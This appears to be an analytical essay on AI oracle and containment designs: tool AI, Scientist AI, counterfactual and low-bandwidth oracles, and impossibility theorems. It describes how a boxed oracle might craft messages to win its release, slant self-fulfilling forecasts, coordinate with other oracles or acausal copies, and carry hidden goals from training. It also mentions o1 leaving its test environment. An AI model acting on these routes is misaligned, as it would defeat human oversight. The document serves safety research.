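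Yudkowsky thinks clever proposals of this kind generally hide the original problem in their second step. Someone might build an oracle and then ask it for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. The oracle can answer usefully only if it already understands well what people mean by "right", and giving an AI that understanding was the difficulty the oracle was supposed to avoid. He claimed that building an oracle would take most of the same theory as building an AI that does the right thing, not that it was impossible. Bostrom was more favourable to the idea, and Yudkowsky wrote that for this reason he reconsidered every year or so how much safety it would provide.

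*Dreams of Friendliness* argues convincingly that answering hard questions takes a powerful search. It is less clear that the search must extend to the outside world. A chess program searches an enormous number of moves, but only moves on a board. It can't represent its opponent's health or its own power supply, so it can't discover that interfering with either would help it win. An oracle that searches for the answer best supported by its data might be limited in the same way. An oracle that searches for the answer whose effect on readers will score best is very different, because modeling and influencing those readers can raise its score. Much of the later argument is about whether designers can build the first kind of oracle without getting the second.

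### A tool that shows its plans

Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people had repeatedly asked him to assess Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute had neglected an obvious alternative, which he called tool AI.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to follow or ignore it. It has no goal of bringing about a particular journey, so it has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two lists of instructions that begin the same way, by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user,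 including the action's likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, as he thought they could in nearly all modern software, they can choose which kind to build.

Karnofsky distinguished his proposed tool from a boxed AI. The oracles he had read about were either hostile machines under restraint or machines carefully designed to want to help, whereas a tool would want nothing. If it needed more data, it could report this and explain why, and people could decide whether to collect the data. It could also help researchers test goals safely before giving one to an agent. He accepted that someone racing for power might build an agent anyway, but doubted that such a person would take the time to use the institute's theory either.

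*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which Yudkowsky published later that year, focuses on how the tool would explain its recommendations. A chess computer can recommend a move, but the full reason for it is a tree of billions of positions. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein folds as predicted. The tool would have to choose among possible explanations, and its designers would have to specify what makes an explanation good.

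If the tool's explanations are judged by their outcomes, it may tell a useful lie. Judging them by whether they leave the user with accurate beliefs can also go wrong, as in an example Yudkowsky adapts from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that death is certain and near. The patient believes it and dies by suicide, which removes the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

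Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the discussion in the comments, using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Karnofsky suggested that programmers could have a version of AIXI print its plan in readable form and answer questions about the plan's effects. They would run the plan only after changing anything that alarmed them. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs. He said its internal model could describe atoms or anything else that predicts those inputs well, and its printed plan would be only a list of output signals.

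A more understandable system would still have to decide which effects to mention. Suppose two plans would get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. An AI that doesn't know people value music may not report this difference, and it couldn't solve the problem by reporting every difference because the list would never end.

Karnofsky conceded that these problems were difficult, but said that software developers solve them all the time. He couldn't read the calculations inside Google Maps either, but the display showed him what he needed. Yudkowsky answered that a route planner is far simpler than a mind. He added that the program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and that nobody could easily explain its recommendations.

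Karnofsky seems right that a program can calculate a plan without carrying it out, and that this removes one source of danger. But Yudkowsky's examples show that manipulation remains a danger. A tool can't manipulate anyone if its programmers have fixed how it displays a route, but someone using it to plan something as complicated as a cancer treatment needs more than a fixed display. The more the tool adapts its explanation to the reader, the more it resembles an AI trying to influence that reader.

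### Pressure to become an agent

Even if tool AIs are safe, people may not be content with them. Gwern argues this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly on economic grounds. Suppose a task takes an hour of computing and an hour of human review. If the computing becomes a hundred times faster, the task still takes just over an hour, because the review is no faster. The better AI becomes, the more its owner gains by dropping the reviewer. Gwern's example from chess suggests that the reviewer may also stop being useful. Human players working with chess programs once beat the programs alone, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

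Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem will learn faster than one that is given a fixed set of data. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it learn from positions that weren't in the records. Gwern added that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

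That last argument does not show how large the advantage is. If a tool could do 95% of what an agent does, a cautious buyer might well prefer the tool. Some of the actions Gwern describes, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, happen entirely inside the computer and threaten no one. Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

*Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 post, argues that a very capable tool, when asked for the best plan, may recommend that it be allowed to act. A good plan uses every available resource well, and the tool is one of those resources. The tool could therefore become an agent without any scheming, if it answers honestly and its owner takes the advice.

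An oracle in one laboratory, like a perfect box, doesn't protect against agents in another. One reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* replied that if AI researchers could cooperate on Friendly AI, they could equally agree to build only oracles. This is fair, but it makes the oracle's safety depend on an agreement. The same is true of the "Tool World" in an economic model by RAND, an American research organisation. In that world AI is restricted to assisting people, whereas in RAND's "Agent World" it can do tasks at least as well as humans and can copy itself.

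Better tools may also make later agents more powerful. *LLMs as a planning overhang* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an agent could use whatever planning tools people had built by the time it appeared. The post considers the awkward conclusion that researchers should build agents sooner, while the tools are still weak. That conclusion assumes that agents are coming regardless and that the early ones would be weak enough to control.

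### Predicting without caring what happens

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed recent proposal for a non-agent, called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The answers are probabilities, so the system can report how unsure it is. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues want it to help scientists, to help build more capable AI safely, and to act as a guardrail by checking what an AI agent proposes to do.

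Scientist AI differs most from an ordinary language model in its training. An ordinary model learns by imitating what people write, including their deceptions, whereas Scientist AI's designers would train it to explain why people write what they do. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, or *AI Safety* (2026) for short, gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The training data would record only that the company said so on a certain date, and the system would have to judge from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

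Its training is also meant to be "consequence-invariant". The system should gain nothing from the effects of its predictions, and so have no reason to manipulate people or acquire influence. This is an attempt to build the oracle that resembles the chess program. Predictions can still have effects, since an election forecast may change the result. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system make some predictions about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no influence. A second copy of the system could block answers likely to do harm.

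Yudkowsky's question about where the goals come from has a better answer here than in the proposals he criticised. The training objective is fixed and has a single best solution, which Bengio and colleagues expect the system to approach as computing power increases. They contrast this with current AI, which experiments suggest may become more prone to deception with more training. However, a real network will only approximate the best solution, and people need to know how it behaves where the approximation is poor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the theory further, with separate cases for accuracy and safety, a safety bound, and a discussion of what a concrete design would require. Its case is still theoretical, which is a different kind of evidence from an experiment on a capable system.

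Using the predictor as a guardrail brings back some of the older difficulties. The guardrail estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is above a limit people have set. Suppose the limit is one in a million, and agents take ten million actions a day, each with a risk just under the limit. About ten a day will cause harm, even if every estimate is perfect. People must also decide what counts as harm, which is again a question about values. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent of it.

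A guardrail also doesn't prevent anyone from using the predictor to make plans. Someone could ask it how likely each of a thousand actions is to make them rich, then have another program carry out the best one. These are the two steps in Karnofsky's instructions for an agent, split between two programs. Bengio and colleagues can say that the predictor is still honest and the human is responsible, but that human may be the owner the Oxford authors worried about.

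### What chat systems have shown so far

Companies first sold general-purpose language models to the public mainly as chat systems, which are close to oracles. Bengio and colleagues say the leading companies are increasingly focused on agents that plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this shift to user demand. Gwern's economic prediction has held up well.

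Gwern's argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without taking any actions. They learned more this way than one would expect if agency were essential to learning. Companies have since added training by trial and error, which has made the models much better at mathematics and programming. Gwern said that one of his worries about tools had seemed mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

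Karnofsky was right that a general AI could exist without anyone writing down a goal for it to maximise, that people could use it by asking questions and reading the replies, and that programmers can choose whether to let it act. But that choice has turned out to be easy to reverse, because a developer can take a model that suggests commands and add a short program that runs them and returns the results. His hope that a tool would give people a clear view of its reasoning has held up less well. Language models readily produce explanations of their answers, but an explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

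That supports Yudkowsky, whose position has problems of its own. He thought it would be very hard to get an AI to understand which consequences matter to people. A current chat model would probably mention the music collection if asked about the burning house, though nobody gave it a formal theory of value. Getting an AI to know what people care about has turned out to be easier than he suggested, at least in familiar cases. This doesn't settle whether the AI will act on that knowledge, or whether it would continue to do so if it were much more capable. The supplement mentions OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. The model was presumably finishing the task because its training had rewarded that.

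Chat models are also weak evidence for or against Scientist AI. Their makers train them to imitate people and then to give answers people like, and Bengio and colleagues want to avoid both. If a chat model flatters or deceives its users, that doesn't show a predictor trained differently would too. A fair test would compare the two on questions where a false answer would change what people do next, and check whether the predictor's mistakes favour any particular outcome.

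## Oracles designed to have no reason to escape

If an oracle's score depends on what happens after people read its answer, it has a reason to influence those people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe two ways of removing that reason or making it harmless. They start from a deliberately pessimistic model. Someone asks the oracle a question, and it chooses one output from a long list. Most outputs end the session with an ordinary reward, but at least one would eventually lead people to release the oracle, which brings the highest possible reward. The model sets no limit on the oracle's intelligence, so the oracle finds the output that leads to release and, because it maximises reward, chooses it.

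Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the oracle could write such a message, without saying what it would contain or arguing that one must exist. They make this assumption because a design that is safe against an arbitrarily clever oracle should also be safe against a weaker one. They also assume the box is otherwise perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

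The staff could switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. It would then gain nothing from a message that leads to its release, but it would gain nothing from a good answer either. Armstrong and O'Rourke get round this with a rare exception called an erasure event. Most of the time, the oracle answers and shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do the staff read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automated scorer stores it, waits to see what happens in the real world, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. They call this design a counterfactual oracle, and its reward is

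R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and o is the oracle's answer. I_E equals 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is highest when o equals E(F), the probability-weighted average of F's possible values.

A common proper scoring rule is squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². Suppose the price F is equally likely to be 0 or 10. If the oracle's answer o is 5, it loses 25 points either way. If it answers 10, it loses nothing half the time and 100 points the other half, or 50 on average. In general, the expected loss is the variance of F plus (E(F) − o)². The oracle's answer doesn't affect the variance, so it does best by answering E(F), which makes the second term zero.

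If an erasure has probability p, the oracle's expected reward is

p · E[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − p) · 0

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second term is zero whatever the oracle says, and p is fixed. The oracle therefore maximises the first term by answering E(F | E), its forecast for a world in which nobody reads the forecast. In that world o cannot influence F, so the oracle has no self-fulfilling prophecy to aim for. The message that leads to release has also lost its appeal. If people are going to read it, the oracle has already received its zero and the session is over, and if a reward is at stake, nobody reads it.

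The algebra works for any p above zero, but a network that learns only from erasures will learn slowly if erasures are rare. At one erasure per hundred questions, collecting 500 scored answers takes about 50,000 questions. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random choice. Under the squared-error rule, every scored answer earns zero or less, so an oracle that could affect the choice would have an incentive to prevent every erasure. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which proposes something similar for predictive models, recommends a true random number generator because a deceptive system could not manipulate it.

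*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the design with diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. Its example of the original problem is a respected oracle that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the oracle is rewarded for being right. In a counterfactual oracle, a coin toss decides between two modes. In read mode, people see the answer but the reward is always zero, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. It can earn a reward only in reward mode, when nobody reads the answer and the answer therefore can't affect anything.

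Other versions include both worlds at once. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world, where people read the answer, and an imagined one that determines the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) confines erasures to the world model that the machine uses for planning, so real users would never lose an answer. But the designers would have to get that model right without the scored examples that real erasures provide.

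### When the forecast changes the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 0.7 times that baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast.

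Company 20 has a baseline of 6, the profit it would make if the oracle published no forecast, so a well-trained oracle forecasts 6. Once people have read this forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would instead look for a number x that comes true when announced. Solving x = 4.2 + 0.6x gives 10.5, a perfectly accurate forecast that is 75% above the baseline.

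In the experiment, the mean squared error fell to zero for the erased forecasts but not for the public ones. More training would not have helped, because the network learns to predict what happens when its forecast is erased. Even if it learns the baselines perfectly, its public forecasts will be too low by 30% of the baseline, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if all the companies come up equally often. The experiment illustrates the algebra well, but it is hardly a test of safety, because a network this small could not have manipulated anyone.

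How much the gap matters depends on what people want to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that when people ask about future risks, they want forecasts that turn out to be wrong because somebody acted on them. If an oracle predicts that a dam will burst in the spring and the owners repair it, the forecast was useful even though it was wrong. A wrong forecast is less useful to a trader who asks about a profit and is told 6. If she knows how the market reacts, she can work out that the real figure will be 7.8. But if she publishes 7.8, the profit becomes 8.88, and if she keeps publishing corrections, it approaches 10.5.

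Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, makes the general objection that once people have read an answer that assumes nobody reads it, the assumption is false, and if the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". Heitzig traces the debate over this problem in the social sciences back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who doubted in 1928 that social events could be predicted at all. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast can exist even though people react to it.

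However, more than one public forecast may be correct, because announcing a forecast can change the outcome. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure accurate. An oracle that chooses among these numbers is therefore choosing her company's chance of success, on grounds she never gave it. A capable system might learn to use that freedom to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

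LawZero, where Bengio and colleagues are developing Scientist AI, doesn't want the predictor to make this choice. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking the predictor only hypothetical questions during training, of the form "if you gave this answer, what would happen?" For company 20, a predictor asked about an answer of 8 should predict a profit of 9. Something outside the predictor then decides what to publish. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assigns this decision to a separate program with written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm.

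Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle follow a fixed rule and report a range. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen without an answer to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by repeatedly asking the oracle and publishing its answer. For company 20 that would be 6 to 10.5, provided that people's reaction to a range always falls within their reactions to the numbers in it. This seems a better answer than 6 for most purposes, since the true profit will fall inside the range. In other cases the range is too wide to help. In Heitzig's worked example, a rule that must include all three of the founder's self-fulfilling values gives a range of 10% to 90%.

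An oracle with real erasures has one clear advantage over these alternatives, because its hypothetical case, in which nobody hears the answer, actually happens often enough to provide data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating their hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem, and Heitzig notes that we can observe the outcome only of the answer the oracle actually gives. If it says 6, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had said 8.

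### A short list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. The staff draw up a list of answers they are confident cannot lead to its release, and the oracle must choose one. In the strictest version, it answers a single question with yes or no. For more general questions, the staff would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers. Nobody knows how to make that estimate for a machine much cleverer than its readers, so the design is most convincing when the list is very short.

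The reward can be simple. If the staff ask which company's shares will do best next week, the oracle might score 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and a proportional score for those in between. On a list of eleven companies, naming the third best would earn 0.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest a way to score questions with no obvious right answer. If the staff ask which research project is most promising, they fund both the oracle's choice and another project chosen at random. They then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did, even if their judgement is subjective. An oracle scored like this has a reason to pick the project that will most impress the staff, which may not be the best one.

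A short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling prophecies, because the oracle now earns its reward in a world where people have read its answer. Naming a share may be enough to make investors buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. For example, the oracle could be asked which of twenty asteroids will pass closest to Earth, since its answer won't change their paths. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

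The reward must also be episodic, so that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, even with careful staff, it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry as much information as about 125 characters of ordinary text. Over months of use, the episodic reward provides much more of the protection than the list does.

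Splitting a question between oracles creates the same difficulty. Suppose the staff are confident that any five-bit message is safe. Five bits allow 2⁵ = 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. Since 32 × 32 = 1,024, they could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can check the first half before asking for the second, they can safely run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before starting the next. If they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles are waiting for rewards at the same time. Each might then supply half of a ten-bit message that leads to their release, because the staff judged each half safe on its own without checking the 1,024 combinations.

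### Finding questions that a machine can mark

A counterfactual oracle needs questions whose answers an automated system can check later, without anyone reading what the oracle said. If the staff ask whether a medical treatment works and the system erases the answer, somebody still has to test the treatment. If nobody would run that test without seeing the answer, the oracle has no reason to answer the question usefully when people can read it.

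*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask either kind of oracle. Armstrong later had to remind entrants to include an automated way of checking the answer. In an example from *Contest* of how to do this, staff want to know which research team to fund. They commit in advance that, if the oracle's answer is erased, they will choose two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the others. Because any team might be chosen, the oracle has to consider all of them.

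Wei Dai, one of the entrants, suggested asking the oracle to predict what a group of people would write if they thought about a problem for a while. If the answer was erased, the people would do the thinking, and the scorer would compare their text with the prediction. Otherwise, the staff would get the prediction immediately. If one answer in a hundred is erased and each project takes a month, the staff would get 99 predictions of similar projects for each month of human work. That would be very useful for such a heavily restricted machine. The method also limits answers to what people could have written themselves, which is probably safer but rules out discoveries that only a superintelligence could make.

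Predictions of this kind are harder to score safely. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the scorer. To score a share price forecast, the scorer looks up the actual price, subtracts and squares, and engineers could make a program that simple very reliable. To compare two essays, it has to judge their meaning. In his own contest entry, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed using a language model for this, but that model would be reading a message from an arbitrarily clever machine that gains from a high mark. A human gatekeeper faces much the same problem. The objection therefore has a good answer for numerical questions but not for open-ended ones.

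When the staff lose an answer to an erasure, they must also resist the temptation to ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects them to ask, it will forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Its forecast then depends on an oracle's influence on people, which the design was meant to prevent. The staff must therefore sometimes go without an answer, even to an urgent question, and the oracle must expect them to do so.

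Hubinger's entry ran into a similar difficulty. After an erasure, a person would produce the correct answer with the oracle's help on smaller questions. Wei Dai asked whether the oracle might slant its help to make the main answer easier to predict. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, replied that it wouldn't if it cared only about its score on the current question, and that if it cared about more, asking it one question after another would be dangerous too. Hubinger considered giving rewards only when the answers to all the smaller questions were also erased. Wei Dai pointed out that people would then have to do everything by hand. If every question needs help with three smaller ones, the tenth level down has 59,049 questions.

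### What training would produce

Armstrong and O'Rourke are pessimistic about the oracle's intelligence, but they optimistically assume that it will try to maximise the reward its designers chose. Designers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it in whatever direction improves its score, not by installing a goal. This produces a network that scores well, but it may have some other goal, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

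In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Hubinger explained why this matters for oracles. One network could aim to maximize only its score on the current question, and another its total score over all questions. When an answer is erased, both do best by forecasting as accurately as they can, so they score the same and training doesn't favor the first. But when people will read the answer, the second network can raise its total score by skewing the answer in ways that make later questions easier. Hubinger concluded that the design works only if people can directly produce a system that pursues the objective they specified. He thought most systems with goals of their own would have goals that extend beyond the erased cases.

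Christiano objected to the contest's reasoning, which asked entrants to show that manipulation would not increase the oracle's reward and to infer that the oracle would not manipulate anyone. The inference works only for an oracle that is trying to get reward. Christiano wanted an argument that a well-behaved system exists among the possible ones and that training will find it. He was less worried about ordinary training, though, because developers usually collect a fixed set of data and look for the network that would have predicted it best. They don't select a network for how its own predictions turn out once people have acted on them, so he doubted that erasures were necessary.

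*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses a similar idea to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous network. Suppose only a small fraction of the networks with about the same training error are dangerous. Training may accidentally make them more common than that, but only by a limited factor. The chance of getting a dangerous network is then at most the fraction multiplied by the factor. If one network in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous networks up to a thousand times more common, the chance is at most one in a million.

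The multiplication is not controversial, so the conclusion depends on how small the fraction and the factor are. The argument for a small fraction covers only harms that take many coordinated errors, such as a long series of false reassurances about a plan, which a random network is very unlikely to produce. The factor should stay small because nothing in training rewards a network for the consequences of its predictions. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is a measurement. A network that predicts well is also extremely unlikely to arise at random, and training finds one anyway. If the abilities that make a network good at predicting also tend to give it goals, dangerous networks might be common among the accurate ones. *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that a network with a hidden goal could still steer its safety-critical answers, but argues that it would have to sacrifice accuracy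 by keeping up a pattern of errors.

This objection is more serious for the counterfactual oracle than for the low-bandwidth one. Erasures remove only one reason to manipulate people, so they don't help if the oracle has another. A list of two or three harmless answers limits even a hostile oracle on a single question, but the protection weakens if the oracle can plan across questions. It would therefore make sense to combine the designs by letting a counterfactual oracle answer only with a number or an item from a short list. Another design, which comes with a theorem, also shuts the questioner in a sealed room until the session ends.

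Experiments on real systems could show how well people cope with an adviser they can't trust. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training friendly chess oracles to help a player win and hostile ones to make the player lose. Both kinds play far better than the player, who knows how likely each kind is but not which is giving the advice. Researchers would look for the probability of a friendly oracle below which the player does better to ignore all advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%, because people would need to trust a superior adviser more before its advice helped them.

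The hostile oracle would have to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, so the experiment would test deception much more directly than the 26 companies did. Miller and colleagues say it could also test part of the counterfactual design. The four of them, including Armstrong, call the oracle approach overall "only moderately promising" and expect it to work for a short time at best.

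### Simulators and other predictors

Even an oracle that sincerely tries to maximise its score might give harmful answers because of what it believes about its situation. A very good predictor has to work out what process is producing its data and scores, and one possibility is that somebody is simulating it. Suppose that beings elsewhere, with enormous computing power, want to influence worlds like ours. They could simulate our history up to the moment when people consult a powerful oracle, and then mark as correct whichever answer suits them. If our oracle concluded that it was more likely to be in one of their simulations than in the original world, it would give the answer they wanted, even though they had never contacted us.

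The scoring rule would then favor a wrong answer. Suppose a share price will be 100, but the simulators will mark 300 as correct, and the oracle assigns a 90% probability to being in a simulation. The answer with the lowest expected squared error is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 100 = 280. The oracle has no wish to escape and does not regard its answer as a lie. Erasures don't prevent this, because the simulators can simulate them too. A wrong share price might do little damage, but staff who asked for a machine design might build whatever the simulators wanted.

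Training partly addresses this problem, because the oracle loses points whenever it gives a distorted answer in a real erasure, which should push it away from theories that often distort its answers. This does little about a theory that agrees with ordinary predictions until one very important question. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers leaves the simulators less room to do harm, and a less capable predictor may never consider the possibility of simulators. The bound in *Safety from Honesty* doesn't help if the ideal predictor would believe in the simulators, because it measures danger by what that predictor would expect. It also leaves open whether the ideal predictor would recognise every hazard.

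An oracle may also regain an incentive to manipulate people through how it reasons about its copies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that an oracle might use acausal decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that others like it will probably make the same choice. Such an oracle might slant an answer that people will read, even though it gets no score for that answer, because its copies would do the same and make the world easier to predict in the cases where it does get a score. *Understanding Agent Incentives* leaves this possibility out because its diagrams assume that an agent considers only what its decision causes. In the contest discussion, Wei Dai called a related worry, that one oracle might manipulate another, "simulation warfare". Making each oracle care only about its current question removes some of these possibilities, but training cannot easily guarantee that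 an oracle will care only about that.

The argument about distant simulators seems a weaker reason for doubt than the problem with training, because it depends on a long chain of guesses about what an ideal reasoner would believe. A more ordinary version is harder to dismiss, because other people may build powerful AI even if the oracle's answer is erased. If the staff ask what a leading scientific journal will publish in ten years, the most accurate prediction may be text that a misaligned AI wrote to influence its readers. The oracle would then pass that text on to people today. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that the imagined world should contain no powerful AI systems, or at least none that anyone listens to. This condition is reasonable for a question about next week's share prices. But people would most like a superintelligence to answer longer-term questions, and for those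 the condition means asking about a future that looks less and less like the real one.

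## What has been proved for and against containment

Arguments about oracles often rest on guesses about what a much cleverer machine would do. Two groups of researchers have tried to replace such guesses with theorems. Their conclusions seem contradictory, but both proofs can be correct because they concern different things. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), a preprint later published in a journal, argues that strict containment is impossible in principle. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a highly capable agent in a sealed room and proves that, under certain assumptions, it would probably end up with no interest in the world outside.

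### A harm-checker that is always right

The impossibility result builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church studied in the 1930s. A solution would be a single procedure that correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input or run forever.

Turing and Church showed independently that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If there were one, a programmer could write a contrary program that reads another program's text and uses the procedure to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. The contrary program would then run forever if the answer was "halts" and stop if the answer was "runs forever". Given its own text, it would do the opposite of what the procedure predicted, so the procedure would be wrong about it.

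Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. This strategy needs a harm-checker, which takes any program and any data about the world and correctly determines whether running the program on that data will harm anyone. They prove that nobody can write one, because it would solve the halting problem.

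Suppose someone has a harm-checker and wants to know whether a program T halts on an input I. They write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T finishes, runs a routine that harms people. T cannot hurt anyone by itself because it only calculates, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts. They can therefore find out whether T halts by using the harm-checker on HaltHarm, without running HaltHarm. This would work for every T and every I, but Turing and Church showed that no general method can decide whether a program halts.

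For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. HaltHarm is then harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, meaning no such number exists. A perfect harm-checker would have to settle a question that mathematicians have been unable to answer since 1742, along with every other question that can be put in this form.

To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program an ordinary computer could and has at least one way of harming people. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they are also true of a laptop that controls a chemical plant. The theorem is about programs in general, and its proof doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent.

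The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one approach to safety over another. Rice's theorem, a more general result that Alfonseca and colleagues also cite, shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. They note that this rules out a general test for superintelligence. It would also rule out a general test for whether a program behaves as a well-meaning AI would, so someone who gives up on containment because of the theorem can't expect a perfect test of goals instead.

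### What the theorem leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. A laboratory could settle for one that errs only by rejecting harmless programs. It might require each program to come with a proof of harmlessness, check the proof mechanically, and reject any program without a valid one. The theorem implies that such a checker must reject infinitely many harmless programs, because otherwise a programmer could list the exceptions and turn it into a perfect checker. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the laboratory would need any of the programs it rejected.

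Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, since they require a contained machine to be free to act whenever it would do no harm. A vault that lets nothing out therefore does not count as containment. Like Chalmers, they object that complete isolation would waste the machine's benefits, but that objection does not depend on computability theory. Their proof even relies on much the same claim that advocates of boxing make about their box. Running T cannot harm anyone, they say, because a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) "is isolated from the external world".

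The laboratory could also run only the kinds of program it knows how to check. Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, accepts that they can verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program from its source code. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues mention that engineers use it for safety-critical tasks such as train scheduling, but they think it can't help with a superintelligence, which would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and information about the whole world to tackle epidemics or poverty.

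That seems right about the machine itself, but the staff might only have to check its answers. If they ask it for a train timetable, they can check that no two trains are on the same track at once, however clever the machine is. This works only if they can write down what would make an answer harmful, which is easy for a timetable and much harder for an economic policy.

The theorem also doesn't apply when there is a time limit. The staff can find out whether HaltHarm will hurt anyone within its first million steps by running T in isolation for a million steps and seeing whether it finishes. A similar test works in principle for any real computer that receives no new input, because its memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without halting, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But even 1,000 bits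 allow about 10³⁰¹ states, so the prediction is no easier to make even though the theorem doesn't apply.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the practical difficulty. A busy beaver is a machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among the simplest Turing machines with a given number of internal states. When they wrote, the best known five-state machine produced 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to prove that about 40 others would run forever. They reasoned that if such tiny programs are this hard to analyze, a superintelligence will be even harder.

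In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a proof checked by computer. So a problem with no general solution can still be solved for particular programs, though this took decades even for programs with five states.

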